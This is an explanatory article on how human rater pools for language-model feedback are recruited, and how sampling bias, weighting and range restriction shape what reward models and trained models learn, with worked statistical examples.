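# Whose preferences a rater pool represents: sampling frames and range restriction in human feedback

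## How human ratings are used, and which population they could represent

In language model development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's answers. Developers pay or invite raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers) to read answers and say which one is better, or whether an answer is harmful. They use these judgements to train the model, to compare it with other models, or to check an automatic grader. A dataset's rater pool is the set of people who supplied its ratings.

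A rater pool is usually tiny compared with the group whose preferences it should represent, and developers tend to fill it with people who are easy to recruit. As a result, the pool's average preference may differ from the group's, and preferences may vary less within the pool, which statisticians call range restriction. How much either error matters depends on how developers use the ratings and whose preferences they wanted to capture.

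### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The basic data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many models. The models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

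Lambert's *Preference Data* describes several interfaces for collecting such pairs. Some show two answers side by side with a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Others use an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Ordinary chatbot users may only see a thumbs-up button. Even when raters use a finer scale, developers often reduce the result to a win or loss before training, so a rater who slightly prefers A counts as much as one who finds B appalling. A win also shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both can be wrong.

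Developers next train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score predicting which answers raters would prefer. It is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

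Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, and the scores have no natural zero that marks an answer as acceptable.

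The formula also has no term for the rater. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, a reward model that fits this pair exactly will score A higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The gap is the same whether 70 raters firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are unsure and would each pick A 70% of the time. In a different pool, where 40 of 100 choose A, the gap becomes −0.41 and B scores higher, even though the answers are the same. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, and that where they don't, the result may fit the intended target population badly. A common repair gives each rater a reliability parameter, so that some raters' choices follow the scores more closely than others'. This helps with careless raters, but it still assumes a single set of scores for everyone, and a rater with different values can look much like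 a careless one.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is the reinforcement learning in "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF. The training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour, because a language model trained only to raise its score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

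Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave out the separate reward model. For the objective just described, the best possible language model gives each answer a probability equal to the earlier model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Rearranging this equation gives the score in terms of the two probabilities, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A developer can therefore put the probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on preference pairs in one stage. The method is simpler and takes less computation, but it changes very little about whose preferences count, because the model still learns from the same pairs from the same pool.

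Ratings are used for ranking finished systems as well as for training. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models, and the site uses their choices to rank the models. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of ranking has the same paired-comparison structure as reward modelling.

Researchers also use human ratings to validate AI judges, language models that grade answers in place of people. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzes 141 safety items graded by a panel of three such judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the grades, while the wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. This kind of analysis can show that judges disagree, but determining which one is right requires data from outside the panel. If the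 standard is human preference, that data has to be human ratings, and a judge that matches them has been shown to agree only with the pool of raters who gave them.

AI feedback has also replaced some human rating in training, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. In constitutional AI, for example, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to candidate answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that somebody must still decide who gets a say in the principles.

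### The survey researcher's chain

Survey researchers have long studied how to learn about many people by asking a few. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher wants to estimate the share of American adults without health insurance and hands out survey invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are more likely than others to have insurance, so the survey will underestimate that share, and handing out more invitations in more waiting rooms will not help.

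Between the population and the finished number lies a chain of steps, and something can go wrong at each of them. The name for the whole account is total survey error. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, carry it over to rating work, and with the waiting-room survey alongside, the match looks like this:

| Link | Insurance survey | Rating work | What can go wrong |
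|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | All American adults | The people whose preferences the ratings should stand for | Nobody has said who they are |
| Sampling frame | People who visit a doctor | Workers registered with a platform or contractor | Coverage error: people outside the frame can never get an invitation |
| Sample | Visitors who get an invitation | Workers who get an offer of the task | Chance, or a skewed choice of whom to invite |
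| Respondents | Visitors who fill in the form | Raters who accept the task and stay with it | Self-selection: people decide for themselves whether to take part, and how much |
| Answers | "Insured" or "not insured" | "A is better", or "harmful" | Measurement error: the answer does not mean what the researcher thinks |

A sampling frame is the list or channel from which a researcher can draw people. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the researcher can correct for unequal chances and calculate a valid margin of error for the population the frame covers. A researcher fills a quota sample until it matches the population on chosen traits, such as age and sex, but doesn't know each person's chance of selection. A convenience sample takes whoever is easy to reach. Quotas can make a convenience sample look much more representative than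 it is. For example, a survey in a doctor's waiting room could match the population on age and sex but would still consist of people who go to the doctor. Crowd platforms recruit much as opt-in surveys do, according to the 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues, so a pool drawn from one is a convenience sample unless someone has added quotas.

Leaving people out of a rater pool biases the results only when the traits that lead people to take part also affect their answers. Eckman and colleagues imagine a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars that park in bike lanes, who is more willing than most people to label photographs of possible violations and also more likely to see a violation in them. But a pool can be unrepresentative in age or income and still give the right answer to a question if age and income don't affect how people answer it.

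Rating work differs from surveys in important ways. A survey has a set number of questions, whereas raters often continue until they choose to stop, so without a cap the most persistent raters supply the most data. A survey also puts its questions to every respondent, while a typical rating project covers thousands of items with about three raters on each, too few to represent a country. Developers want a model that predicts judgements on new items and don't particularly need an estimate of public opinion on any single one. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the population's views need to show up across the items as a whole, which is a looser requirement than a survey's but still not a trivial one. Raters also see only the prompts that somebody selected for them, and that selection has its own errors.

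### Who answers, and what the answer means

The first four links of the chain concern representation (who answers), and the last concerns measurement (what the answers mean). They need different remedies, because a better sampling frame will not fix a badly worded question and better wording will not bring in people whom the frame leaves out.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think the field has neglected measurement. People asked for an opinion will often make one up on the spot to be cooperative, and may give a different one a month later. Some raters take "helpful" to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others practical. Two raters who disagree about which answer is more helpful may therefore be answering different questions, and a consistency check will not catch this, because each rater can be consistent. Ghafouri and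 colleagues used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, and found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Those large effects support the argument that developers should check whether a response expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They also show how hard it is to separate measurement error from representation error in practice, because dropping inconsistent raters changes the pool. If those raters were more often people working in a second language, for example, a filter meant to improve measurement would have made the pool less representative.

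In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) model a label statistically as a true value plus three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and momentary noise such as tiredness. In their fact-checking examples, a vague claim about coffee curing depression misleads everyone who sees it, a rater with less medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, and another rater calls a claim about Venus true on one occasion and false on the next. This model assumes that each item has one true label, so they add a second version for subjective tasks, in which the true value may differ from rater to rater.

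The two versions differ in what counts as a mistake. If there is a fact to get right, a rater's stable tendency is an error, and the developer should train it away or average it out. If the rating expresses a preference, much of that tendency is what the developer set out to collect, and the pool should contain such tendencies in the same proportions as the target population. Agreement between raters cannot settle which case applies, because high agreement may mean either that the question has a clear answer or that the raters resemble one another.

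### Users, people affected, citizens or experts

Assessing whether raters are representative requires a named target population, and developers seldom name one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim to match human preferences has no definite meaning unless the population is specified. In their hypothetical example, two groups are of equal size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose answer A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%. A claim that this model matches human preferences would therefore be true of the two groups combined but false of each group separately.

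Raters could represent the people who use the product, which is the obvious choice, or everyone the product affects, a larger and much vaguer group. The two are often mentioned together. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, said that their raters did not represent the full range of people who would use the models or be affected by them. Eckman and colleagues raise the choice between the two populations in a footnote and leave it for later work.

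The choice of which population to sample can change what a system learns. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the case of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. The occupants would like to arrive sooner, while everyone else would rather the car used less energy. One study that Baum cites found a 13% spread in energy efficiency per mile depending on how the car was programmed. Even a perfect random sample of occupants would leave out the people outside the car who breathe its exhaust. Baum calls the question of whose views to include the problem of standing, and argues that designers cannot leave it to the process itself, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate, as when men in the United States and elsewhere voted to give women the vote.

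Conitzer and colleagues favor the people affected, and accept that some of them, such as small children, would need others to represent them. This ideal is appealing but hard to sample from, since no list of the people affected by a chatbot exists. A company does have a list of its account holders, and many countries keep registers from which a researcher can sample residents or voters. The citizens of a country may be a poor match for the users of a global product, but researchers can sample them, and they have an established claim to decide things together. Some questions need experts rather than any of these groups. For example, people who know about medicines should judge whether a stated dose is safe, because a representative sample of the public would mostly be guessing.

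### Three roles for a rater

The right population depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Under *evidence*, raters supply information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's beliefs. Under *authority*, raters have a right to decide as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even where they disagree.

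Coyne considers a rater who must say whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a user asks for a plan for a five-day fast, the model supplies one, and the rater sees two buttons, "harmful" and "not harmful".

If the role is extension, the rater should give the rating that the company's designers would give. The right raters are people who predict this well, and the designers can test candidates by comparing their answers with the designers' own and dropping those who disagree too often. InstructGPT came close to this model. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Coyne calls complaints that such a pool is unrepresentative "misplaced". The pool was never a sample of the public, and one would expect it to lean towards people who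 resemble the designers.

When ratings serve as evidence about a fact, raters judge whether the plan would injure people who followed it. Doctors belong in the pool, and so do people who have had an eating disorder, who may see a danger that others miss. The pool needs a wide range of relevant knowledge, but each group need not appear in proportion to its numbers. Agreement between raters is a sensible check because they are all judging the same fact.

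Ratings may instead be used as evidence of the community's standards, such as whether people in general would regard an answer as harmful. The pool should then mirror the community or consist of people who are unusually good at judging its views. Agreement among raters is no longer a sign of quality, because if the public splits 60 to 40, a good pool will too. The developer should keep that percentage instead of recording only "harmful".

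When ratings are used as authority, the raters decide whether the model may give such answers. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Because nobody elected them, their claim to decide rests on random and representative selection and on the company's agreement to be bound. This is close to sortition, the choice of a panel by lottery subject to quotas, which citizens' assemblies use and which Conitzer and colleagues suggest as a model for choosing raters. If a company picks raters because they agree with it, they lose the independence that gave their verdict its authority. One objection is that raters can hardly have authority over a company that recruits, instructs and pays them. Coyne replies that governments often set up agencies at arm's length, some of which supervise the governments that created them. The comparison shows that the arrangement is possible, but also that it requires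 many conditions, none of which an ordinary contract for rating work provides.

The same two-option rating task can therefore require four different rater pools, and a skewed pool is a problem in only some of these cases. Coyne does not think ratings should play the same role for every question. Designers can decide a model's tone of voice, ratings of offensiveness should serve as evidence of community standards, and raters should have the authority to decide whether a model takes a stand on a political controversy.

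The exemption for extension is limited. If the designers want the model to follow the community's idea of harm, then raters who extend that wish need to track the community, and the designers again need a suitable pool. Reusing data also weakens the exemption. Rafailov and colleagues remark that practitioners would like to train on preference datasets that are already public, and a team that does so is extending the judgement of another team's designers, perhaps without knowing what it was. Coyne warns of pipelines that their makers describe in terms of evidence or authority but run as extension, which can make the raters seem responsible for the model's behaviour when the designers still are.

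Raters often cannot tell which role they have. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and conscientious raters could read that as a request to apply company policy, give their own opinion, or guess what most people think. Coyne suspects that this ambiguity explains some of the low agreement between raters in published work. Ratings collected under such instructions mix these interpretations, so no single target population fits all of them.

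## How selection shifts the average preference

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the target population would choose a blunt answer over a gentle one. The share among raters will be biased if people who prefer one answer are more willing to take part than people who prefer the other. Statisticians can express this condition as an exact formula, which also shows which corrections can work.

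### Participation and judgement

Give each person in the target population a chance of taking part, $p$, and a judgement, $Y$, which is 1 for the blunt answer and 0 for the gentle one. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives the bias of the participants' average as

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, Y)}{\bar{p}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of taking part. To get the covariance, multiply each person's distance from the average participation rate by their distance from the average judgement, and average the result over the whole population. It is positive when people who are keener than average to take part also like the blunt answer more than average.

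For example, suppose a population has two equal groups. Group A prefers the blunt answer 80% of the time and group B 30%, so the population average is 55%. Nine in 10,000 people from group A become raters but only one in 10,000 from group B, an average of five in 10,000. Within each group, whether people become raters is unrelated to which answer they prefer. Group A's participation rate is four in 10,000 above average and its preference is 25 points above average. Group B is below both averages by the same amounts. For each group, the product of the two differences is 4/10,000 × 0.25, or one in 10,000, so the covariance is also one in 10,000. Dividing it by the average participation rate of five in 10,000 gives a bias of 0.20, so the rater pool's average is 75% instead of 55%.

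The bias depends only on the groups' relative rates, because the covariance is divided by the average rate. If the developer recruited more heavily through the same channel and raised both rates tenfold, to 90 raters per 10,000 people in group A and 10 per 10,000 in group B, the covariance and the average rate would also rise tenfold, and the bias would still be 20 points.

The same arithmetic applies when raters do different amounts of work, with each person's expected number of ratings in place of $p$. A pool with equal numbers from both groups still gives 75% if each rater from group A completes nine times as many comparisons as each rater from the other group.

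People outside the sampling frame have a $p$ of zero. For a random sample of the frame, Bethlehem shows that the bias equals the share of the population left out times the difference between the average inside the frame and the average outside it. If a frame omits a fifth of the population, and 60% of people inside it but only 30% of those outside prefer the blunt answer, the sample will give 60% instead of the true 54%. Bethlehem was writing about web surveys when many European households had no internet access, and doubted that wider access would necessarily solve the problem. The group left out would shrink, but its remaining members might be increasingly different from everyone else.

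Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) draw the reasoning behind their cyclist example as a diagram with two arrows that start from the rater's characteristics. One leads to the propensity to take part and the other to the propensity to give a particular label, so the two propensities can be correlated even though neither causes the other.

A developer can weaken the left arrow in the diagram by changing who takes part. A random sample whose members all agreed to rate would remove that arrow, but Eckman and colleagues note that many people have no interest in labelling data for AI models. A developer can weaken the right arrow by using training, examples and feedback to make raters' characteristics affect their answers less. This approach suits factual tasks better than preferences. For instance, raters in the United States are more likely than raters in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image,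 and clearer instructions might reduce that difference. The remaining option is to leave both arrows in place and correct for them afterwards by weighting.

### From a biased average to a biased reward

The reward gap is again the logarithm of the odds in the pool. The table compares the blunt and gentle answers under three pools, and the last column gives the share of the trained language model's answers that are blunt.

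| Rater pool | Raters choosing the blunt answer | Reward gap in its favor | Blunt answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B, like the population | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 90% A | 75% | 1.10 | over 99.9% |
| 90% B | 35% | −0.62 | 0.2% |

The figures from the two skewed pools are each 20 points off the population's, in opposite directions. When 90% of raters come from group A, the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, but the gap between their scores is more than five times as large as it should be. When 90% come from group B, the gentle answer scores higher, although most of the population prefers the blunt one.

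According to Liu and colleagues, training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, up to a constant that is the same for both answers, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ is the strength of the drift penalty. The last column applies this factor, assuming that the earlier model gave the two answers equally often and that $\tau$ is 0.1, which in effect multiplies the reward gap by ten. If $\tau$ were 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' shares of 55%, 75% and 35%. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate sampling error into a nearly total change in behavior. It also turns the representative pool's narrow majority into a large one, so better sampling can correct which answer wins but won't stop training from exaggerating its majority.

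A skewed pool does not shift every score. If 70% of both groups prefer one answer to another, any mixture of them gives 70% and a gap of 0.85. The damage is limited to pairs on which the over-represented group differs from the rest, and a developer may have trouble finding them, because a test set rated by the same pool has the same skew. The reward model would predict those test ratings well and still be wrong about the population. (A lopsided pool can also contain less disagreement than the population does, which is a separate problem of range restriction.)

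### Why more raters do not help

More raters reduce random error, and it is tempting to think that a large enough pool must be close to the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows why this fails:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population in the pool, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judgement in the population, which is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's judgement and a variable that is 1 for people in the pool and 0 for everyone else. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

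The identity is the covariance formula rewritten for the people who actually took part. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 for a share $f$ of people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing this standard deviation by the average participation rate, which is now $f$, gives the middle term. Because this is algebra, it holds for any pool and any recruitment method, provided the recorded judgements are the raters' real ones.

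Suppose 50,000 raters represent 260 million adults, opinion is evenly split, and the correlation is 0.005. The sampled share is about 0.00019, the middle term is about 72, and the error is 0.005 × 72 × 0.5, or 18 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 50,000 people is less than half a point. A simple random sample of eight people would have a typical error of 18 points, so the pool's effective sample size, in Meng's sense, is eight. When the sampled share is small, the effective sample size is roughly $f/\rho^2$.

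A correlation of 0.005 is substantial when the sampled share is this small. It means that about 2.6 in 10,000 of the people who prefer the blunt answer become raters, compared with 1.2 in 10,000 of those who prefer the gentle one. Even if every rater preferred the blunt answer, the correlation could not exceed 0.014. In a random sample, it would typically be around 0.00006.

Extra raters reduce the bias only if they bring in a different mix of people. If the pool grew to 500,000 through the same channel, both participation rates would rise tenfold, and by the covariance formula the bias would still be 18 points. In Meng's identity, the correlation would rise from 0.005 to 0.016, cancelling the gain from the larger pool. If the correlation had stayed at 0.005, the 500,000 raters would have been as accurate as a random sample of 77, and the error would have fallen to about six points.

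The pool alone can't show whether 0.005 is a realistic figure, because everyone in it took part. Checking the figure requires knowing the right answer from another source, such as an election result. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large online survey before the 2016 US election, meaning that they were under-represented. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the calculation for 2024 with the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults. The correlation for Trump voters was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after a correction for turnout. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19, barely more than the 88 respondents in Wyoming, who were equivalent to a random sample of 17.

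*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with official counts of first Covid-19 doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week had an effective sample size below ten in April 2021, and by May its estimate was 17 points too high. The estimate from an Axios–Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited at random by post, was about four points too high by mid-May, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. For India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports average errors of 37% for a survey with around 25,000 responses and 14% for one with around 2,700.

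These comparisons don't show that small samples are safer. Bradley and colleagues looked at three further small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. Their correlation also includes any error from misreporting, so selection may not account for all of the error. The consistent finding is that the large surveys were inaccurate despite their size, which made their margins of error misleadingly narrow.

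Nobody has an official count of which chatbot answers the public prefers, so the election figure can only illustrate what might happen in a rater pool. The correlation will also differ from question to question. For example, people who do online piecework may be twice as likely as others to favor short answers but judge jokes the same way others do. Meng stresses that data quality always depends on the purpose, and that one dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another.

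### How weighting works

Weighting means counting some raters more than others so that the pool's make-up matches the target population. In post-stratification, the simplest form, a developer divides the population into groups and weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

Suppose a pool has 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, and the population is split evenly between them. Each rater from group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each rater from group B gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so both groups have a total weight of 50. Weighting changes the share of the pool that would choose the blunt answer from 70% to 55%, which is the correct figure for the population.

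The correction has a price, because half of the result now rests on 20 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = 64$$

The 100 weighted raters give about as precise an average as 64 equally weighted raters. If the pool were split 90 to 10 between the two groups, the equivalent number would be 36. If it were split 99 to 1, the number would be only four, because one rater would represent half the population.

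*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) distinguishes Kish's effective sample size from Meng's. Kish's reflects only the extra random error from unequal weights, while Meng's also includes any remaining bias. For the Facebook survey, Kish's formula would give an effective size of roughly 170,000 a week, based on the reported weighting, while Meng's gives fewer than ten. The 64 in the example is therefore a best case, which assumes the weights have removed all of the bias.

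Developers usually want to match several traits at once, but may know the population's totals only for each trait, not for every combination. Raking adjusts the weights one trait at a time. The developer scales them to match the population by age, then by education, which slightly upsets the match on age, and repeats both steps until both traits match. The combinations may still be wrong. A raked pool can have the right shares of young people and of people without degrees, but hardly any young people without degrees.

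Other methods rely more on models, and Eckman and colleagues describe two. Propensity weighting estimates each person's chance of taking part and gives more weight to the kinds of people who rarely do. Multilevel regression with post-stratification uses a model to estimate each subgroup's view, then averages these estimates, weighted by population share. In their course, they note that machine-learning researchers typically make no such corrections.

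Preference training can easily incorporate weights by multiplying each comparison's loss by its rater's weight. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) also divides each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they supplied, so that raters who supply more comparisons don't count for more. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reaches a similar result by duplicating ratings from under-represented groups.

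### What weights cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters, because the group's weight would be its population share divided by zero. The developer can merge the group with a similar one, but must then assume that both have the same preferences, and the pool has no data to test that assumption. Gaps in the sampling frame are therefore more serious than low participation by people within it.

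Even when every group is present in the pool, post-stratification removes the bias only if, within each group, people who take part give the same judgements on average as people who don't. Suppose a developer weights by age, but participation depends on enthusiasm for AI. In every age group, half the people are enthusiasts, and they are three times as likely as the others to take part. The blunt answer is preferred by 70% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others, so the population figure is again 55%. Three quarters of the raters in each age group will be enthusiasts, and 62.5% of the pool will choose the blunt answer. Weighting by age doesn't change this result, because every age group has the same error. If the pool's age mix differed from the population's, weighting would reduce the effective sample size without reducing the bias.

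Surveys show the same pattern. *The Accuracy of Measurements* found that opt-in internet panels were the least accurate of the sources it compared, and that post-stratification on demographics didn't change this. Chooi found too few Trump voters in the 2024 election survey, even though it had matched its respondents to census data on traits such as gender and race. Weights that included people's actual votes removed most of the error, but were only available after the election. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey weighted by age, sex, race and education, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points.

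Sometimes people take part because of the judgement they want to give. Bethlehem describes a Dutch book prize decided by an open online vote in 2005. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% of them chose a new translation of the Bible, which was not among the nominees. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper had campaigned for it. Weighting the voters by age and sex would not have recovered the Dutch public's taste, because voters in every age group were largely people the campaign had reached.

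Weighting on better traits would help, and Eckman and colleagues argue that researchers first need to learn what motivates people to become raters. Age and education are easy to ask about, but attitudes to technology or reasons for doing the work may matter more. But some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy. No census records attitudes, so the population's figures also have to come from a separate random survey. Bethlehem shows that the precision of the weighted result then depends largely on the size of that survey. If a developer weighted 50,000 raters to match the attitudes of 1,000 randomly chosen people, the effective sample size would be on the order of 1,000.

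Chooi instead estimated the correlation from the 2016 election and subtracted the error it implied for 2024. This cut the typical error in Trump's share across the states from 13 points to five. It worked because the correlation had changed little in eight years, and Chooi warns that it may not stay stable. A developer has no past election result from which to estimate the correlation, and would need a random sample of people to rate at least some of the same answers.

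Bradley and colleagues compared the effect of recruitment with that of weighting. They reweighted the Axios–Ipsos responses from March 2021 using only age and gender, the main traits in the Facebook survey's weights, and the resulting estimate was two points too high. The Facebook survey had about 180 times as many respondents and similar weights, but its estimate for the same period was 11 points too high.

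## How range restriction hides differences between people

A rater pool can have the right average preference and still contain too little variety. Suppose a developer recruits only political moderates. On a question where the left prefers one answer and the right prefers the other, the moderates' average may be close to the public's. But a researcher who used this pool to test whether politics affects preferences would find only a weak correlation, because the people whose politics differ most are missing. This problem is called range restriction. It occurs when the pool varies less on some variable than the target population does, and it distorts correlations and measures of agreement.

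### Where the idea comes from

Karl Pearson worked out the basic mathematics in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection changes the variability and correlation of organs. Psychologists later applied it to selection tests. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but can measure performance only among the people it hired, most of whom did well on the test.

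Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, a report on the US Army Air Forces' wartime research, describes how the Air Forces tested 1,036 men and sent all of them into pilot training, whatever their scores. A composite aptitude score correlated 0.64 with success in training, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Among the 136 men who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war, the same score correlated only 0.18. The correlation for a test of mechanical principles fell from 0.44 to 0.03, and for a coordination test from 0.40 to −0.03. An analyst who had data on only the 136 would probably have discarded both tests. The drop is too large to ignore, although Thorndike warns that the exact values are unstable in so small a group.

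Thorndike's report and a 1949 textbook made Pearson's formulas standard in personnel psychology, and a 2000 review by Sackett and Yang extended the list of ways restriction can arise. Most of the literature is about hiring, but Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) point out in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* that the same issues apply to any use of a correlation. For a rater pool, a trait such as age or political outlook takes the place of the test score, and a preference takes the place of job performance.

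### What happens when the spread halves

Suppose the correlation between caution and a preference for answers with safety warnings is 0.50 across the population. People one standard deviation more cautious than average will then, on average, like warnings half a standard deviation more than the population does. People who are equally cautious still differ in how much they like warnings. If the preference has a variance of 1 across the population, its variance among equally cautious people is 1 − 0.50², or 0.75, and caution accounts for the other 0.25.

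Now suppose the developer recruits a pool in which caution has only half the population's spread. If recruitment depends only on caution, the line keeps its slope and the variance around it stays at 0.75. The variance that caution accounts for falls by a factor of four, from 0.25 to 0.0625, because variance is proportional to the square of the spread. Caution now accounts for 0.0625 of a total variance of 0.8125, or about 8%, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.28.

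In general, if $r$ is the population's correlation and $u$ is the trait's standard deviation in the pool divided by its standard deviation in the population,

$$r_{\text{pool}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A weaker correlation is also harder to detect. With the usual 5% significance test, a researcher needs about 29 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50, but about 100 to detect one of 0.28. Researchers who study a small sample from a narrow pool can easily conclude that a trait makes no difference when it makes a large difference in the population.

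This error is separate from a biased average, though the same recruitment channel often causes both. If the developer took only the more cautious half of the population, the pool's average would shift and its spread would shrink. If the developer took the middle half, the average caution and average preference would both match the population's, so checking only averages would not reveal the problem. But the spread would be only 38% of the population's, and the correlation would drop from 0.50 to 0.21.

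Range restriction and measurement error both weaken correlations, but measurement error adds noise to the ratings, while range restriction removes real differences between the people who give them. Hunter, Schmidt and Le point out in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* that a given amount of measurement error multiplies every correlation by the same factor, whereas the effect of range restriction depends on the size of the correlation. Halving the spread cuts a correlation of 0.10 to about 0.05, but one of 0.90 only to 0.72. Asking each rater the same question several times averages out much of the noise, but it doesn't add anyone new to the pool.

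### Correcting for restriction

The formula can be run backwards. If $U$ is the population's standard deviation divided by the pool's, the estimate for the population is

$$r = \frac{U\,r_{\text{pool}}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{\text{pool}}^2 + U^2 r_{\text{pool}}^2}}$$

In the example, $U$ is 2, and putting 0.277 into the formula recovers 0.50. The researcher needs to know how much the trait varies in the population, and a census can provide that information for age but not for caution.

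The correction makes the estimate less certain. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, calculated the loss of precision for samples of 100 in which the corrected correlation is 0.50. The last column shows how many more people the researcher would need for the corrected figure to be as precise as the uncorrected one from the original 100.

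| Pool's spread relative to the population's | Correlation in the pool | Standard error before correction | Standard error after correction | Extra people needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 71% | 0.38 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 35 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 117 |
| 33% | 0.19 | 0.096 | 0.198 | 328 |

A rough 95% interval around the corrected 0.50 runs from 0.24 to 0.76 at half the spread. At a third of the spread, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be much use.

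These figures assume that the relationship between trait and preference is a straight line across the whole population, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. In the studies that Dunbar and Linn reviewed, the correction tended to be too small when the line flattened at the extremes, and too large when the scatter was smaller at the extremes than in the middle. They think undercorrection is more common in practice, but they describe a study of seven Navy training schools in which overcorrection was common.

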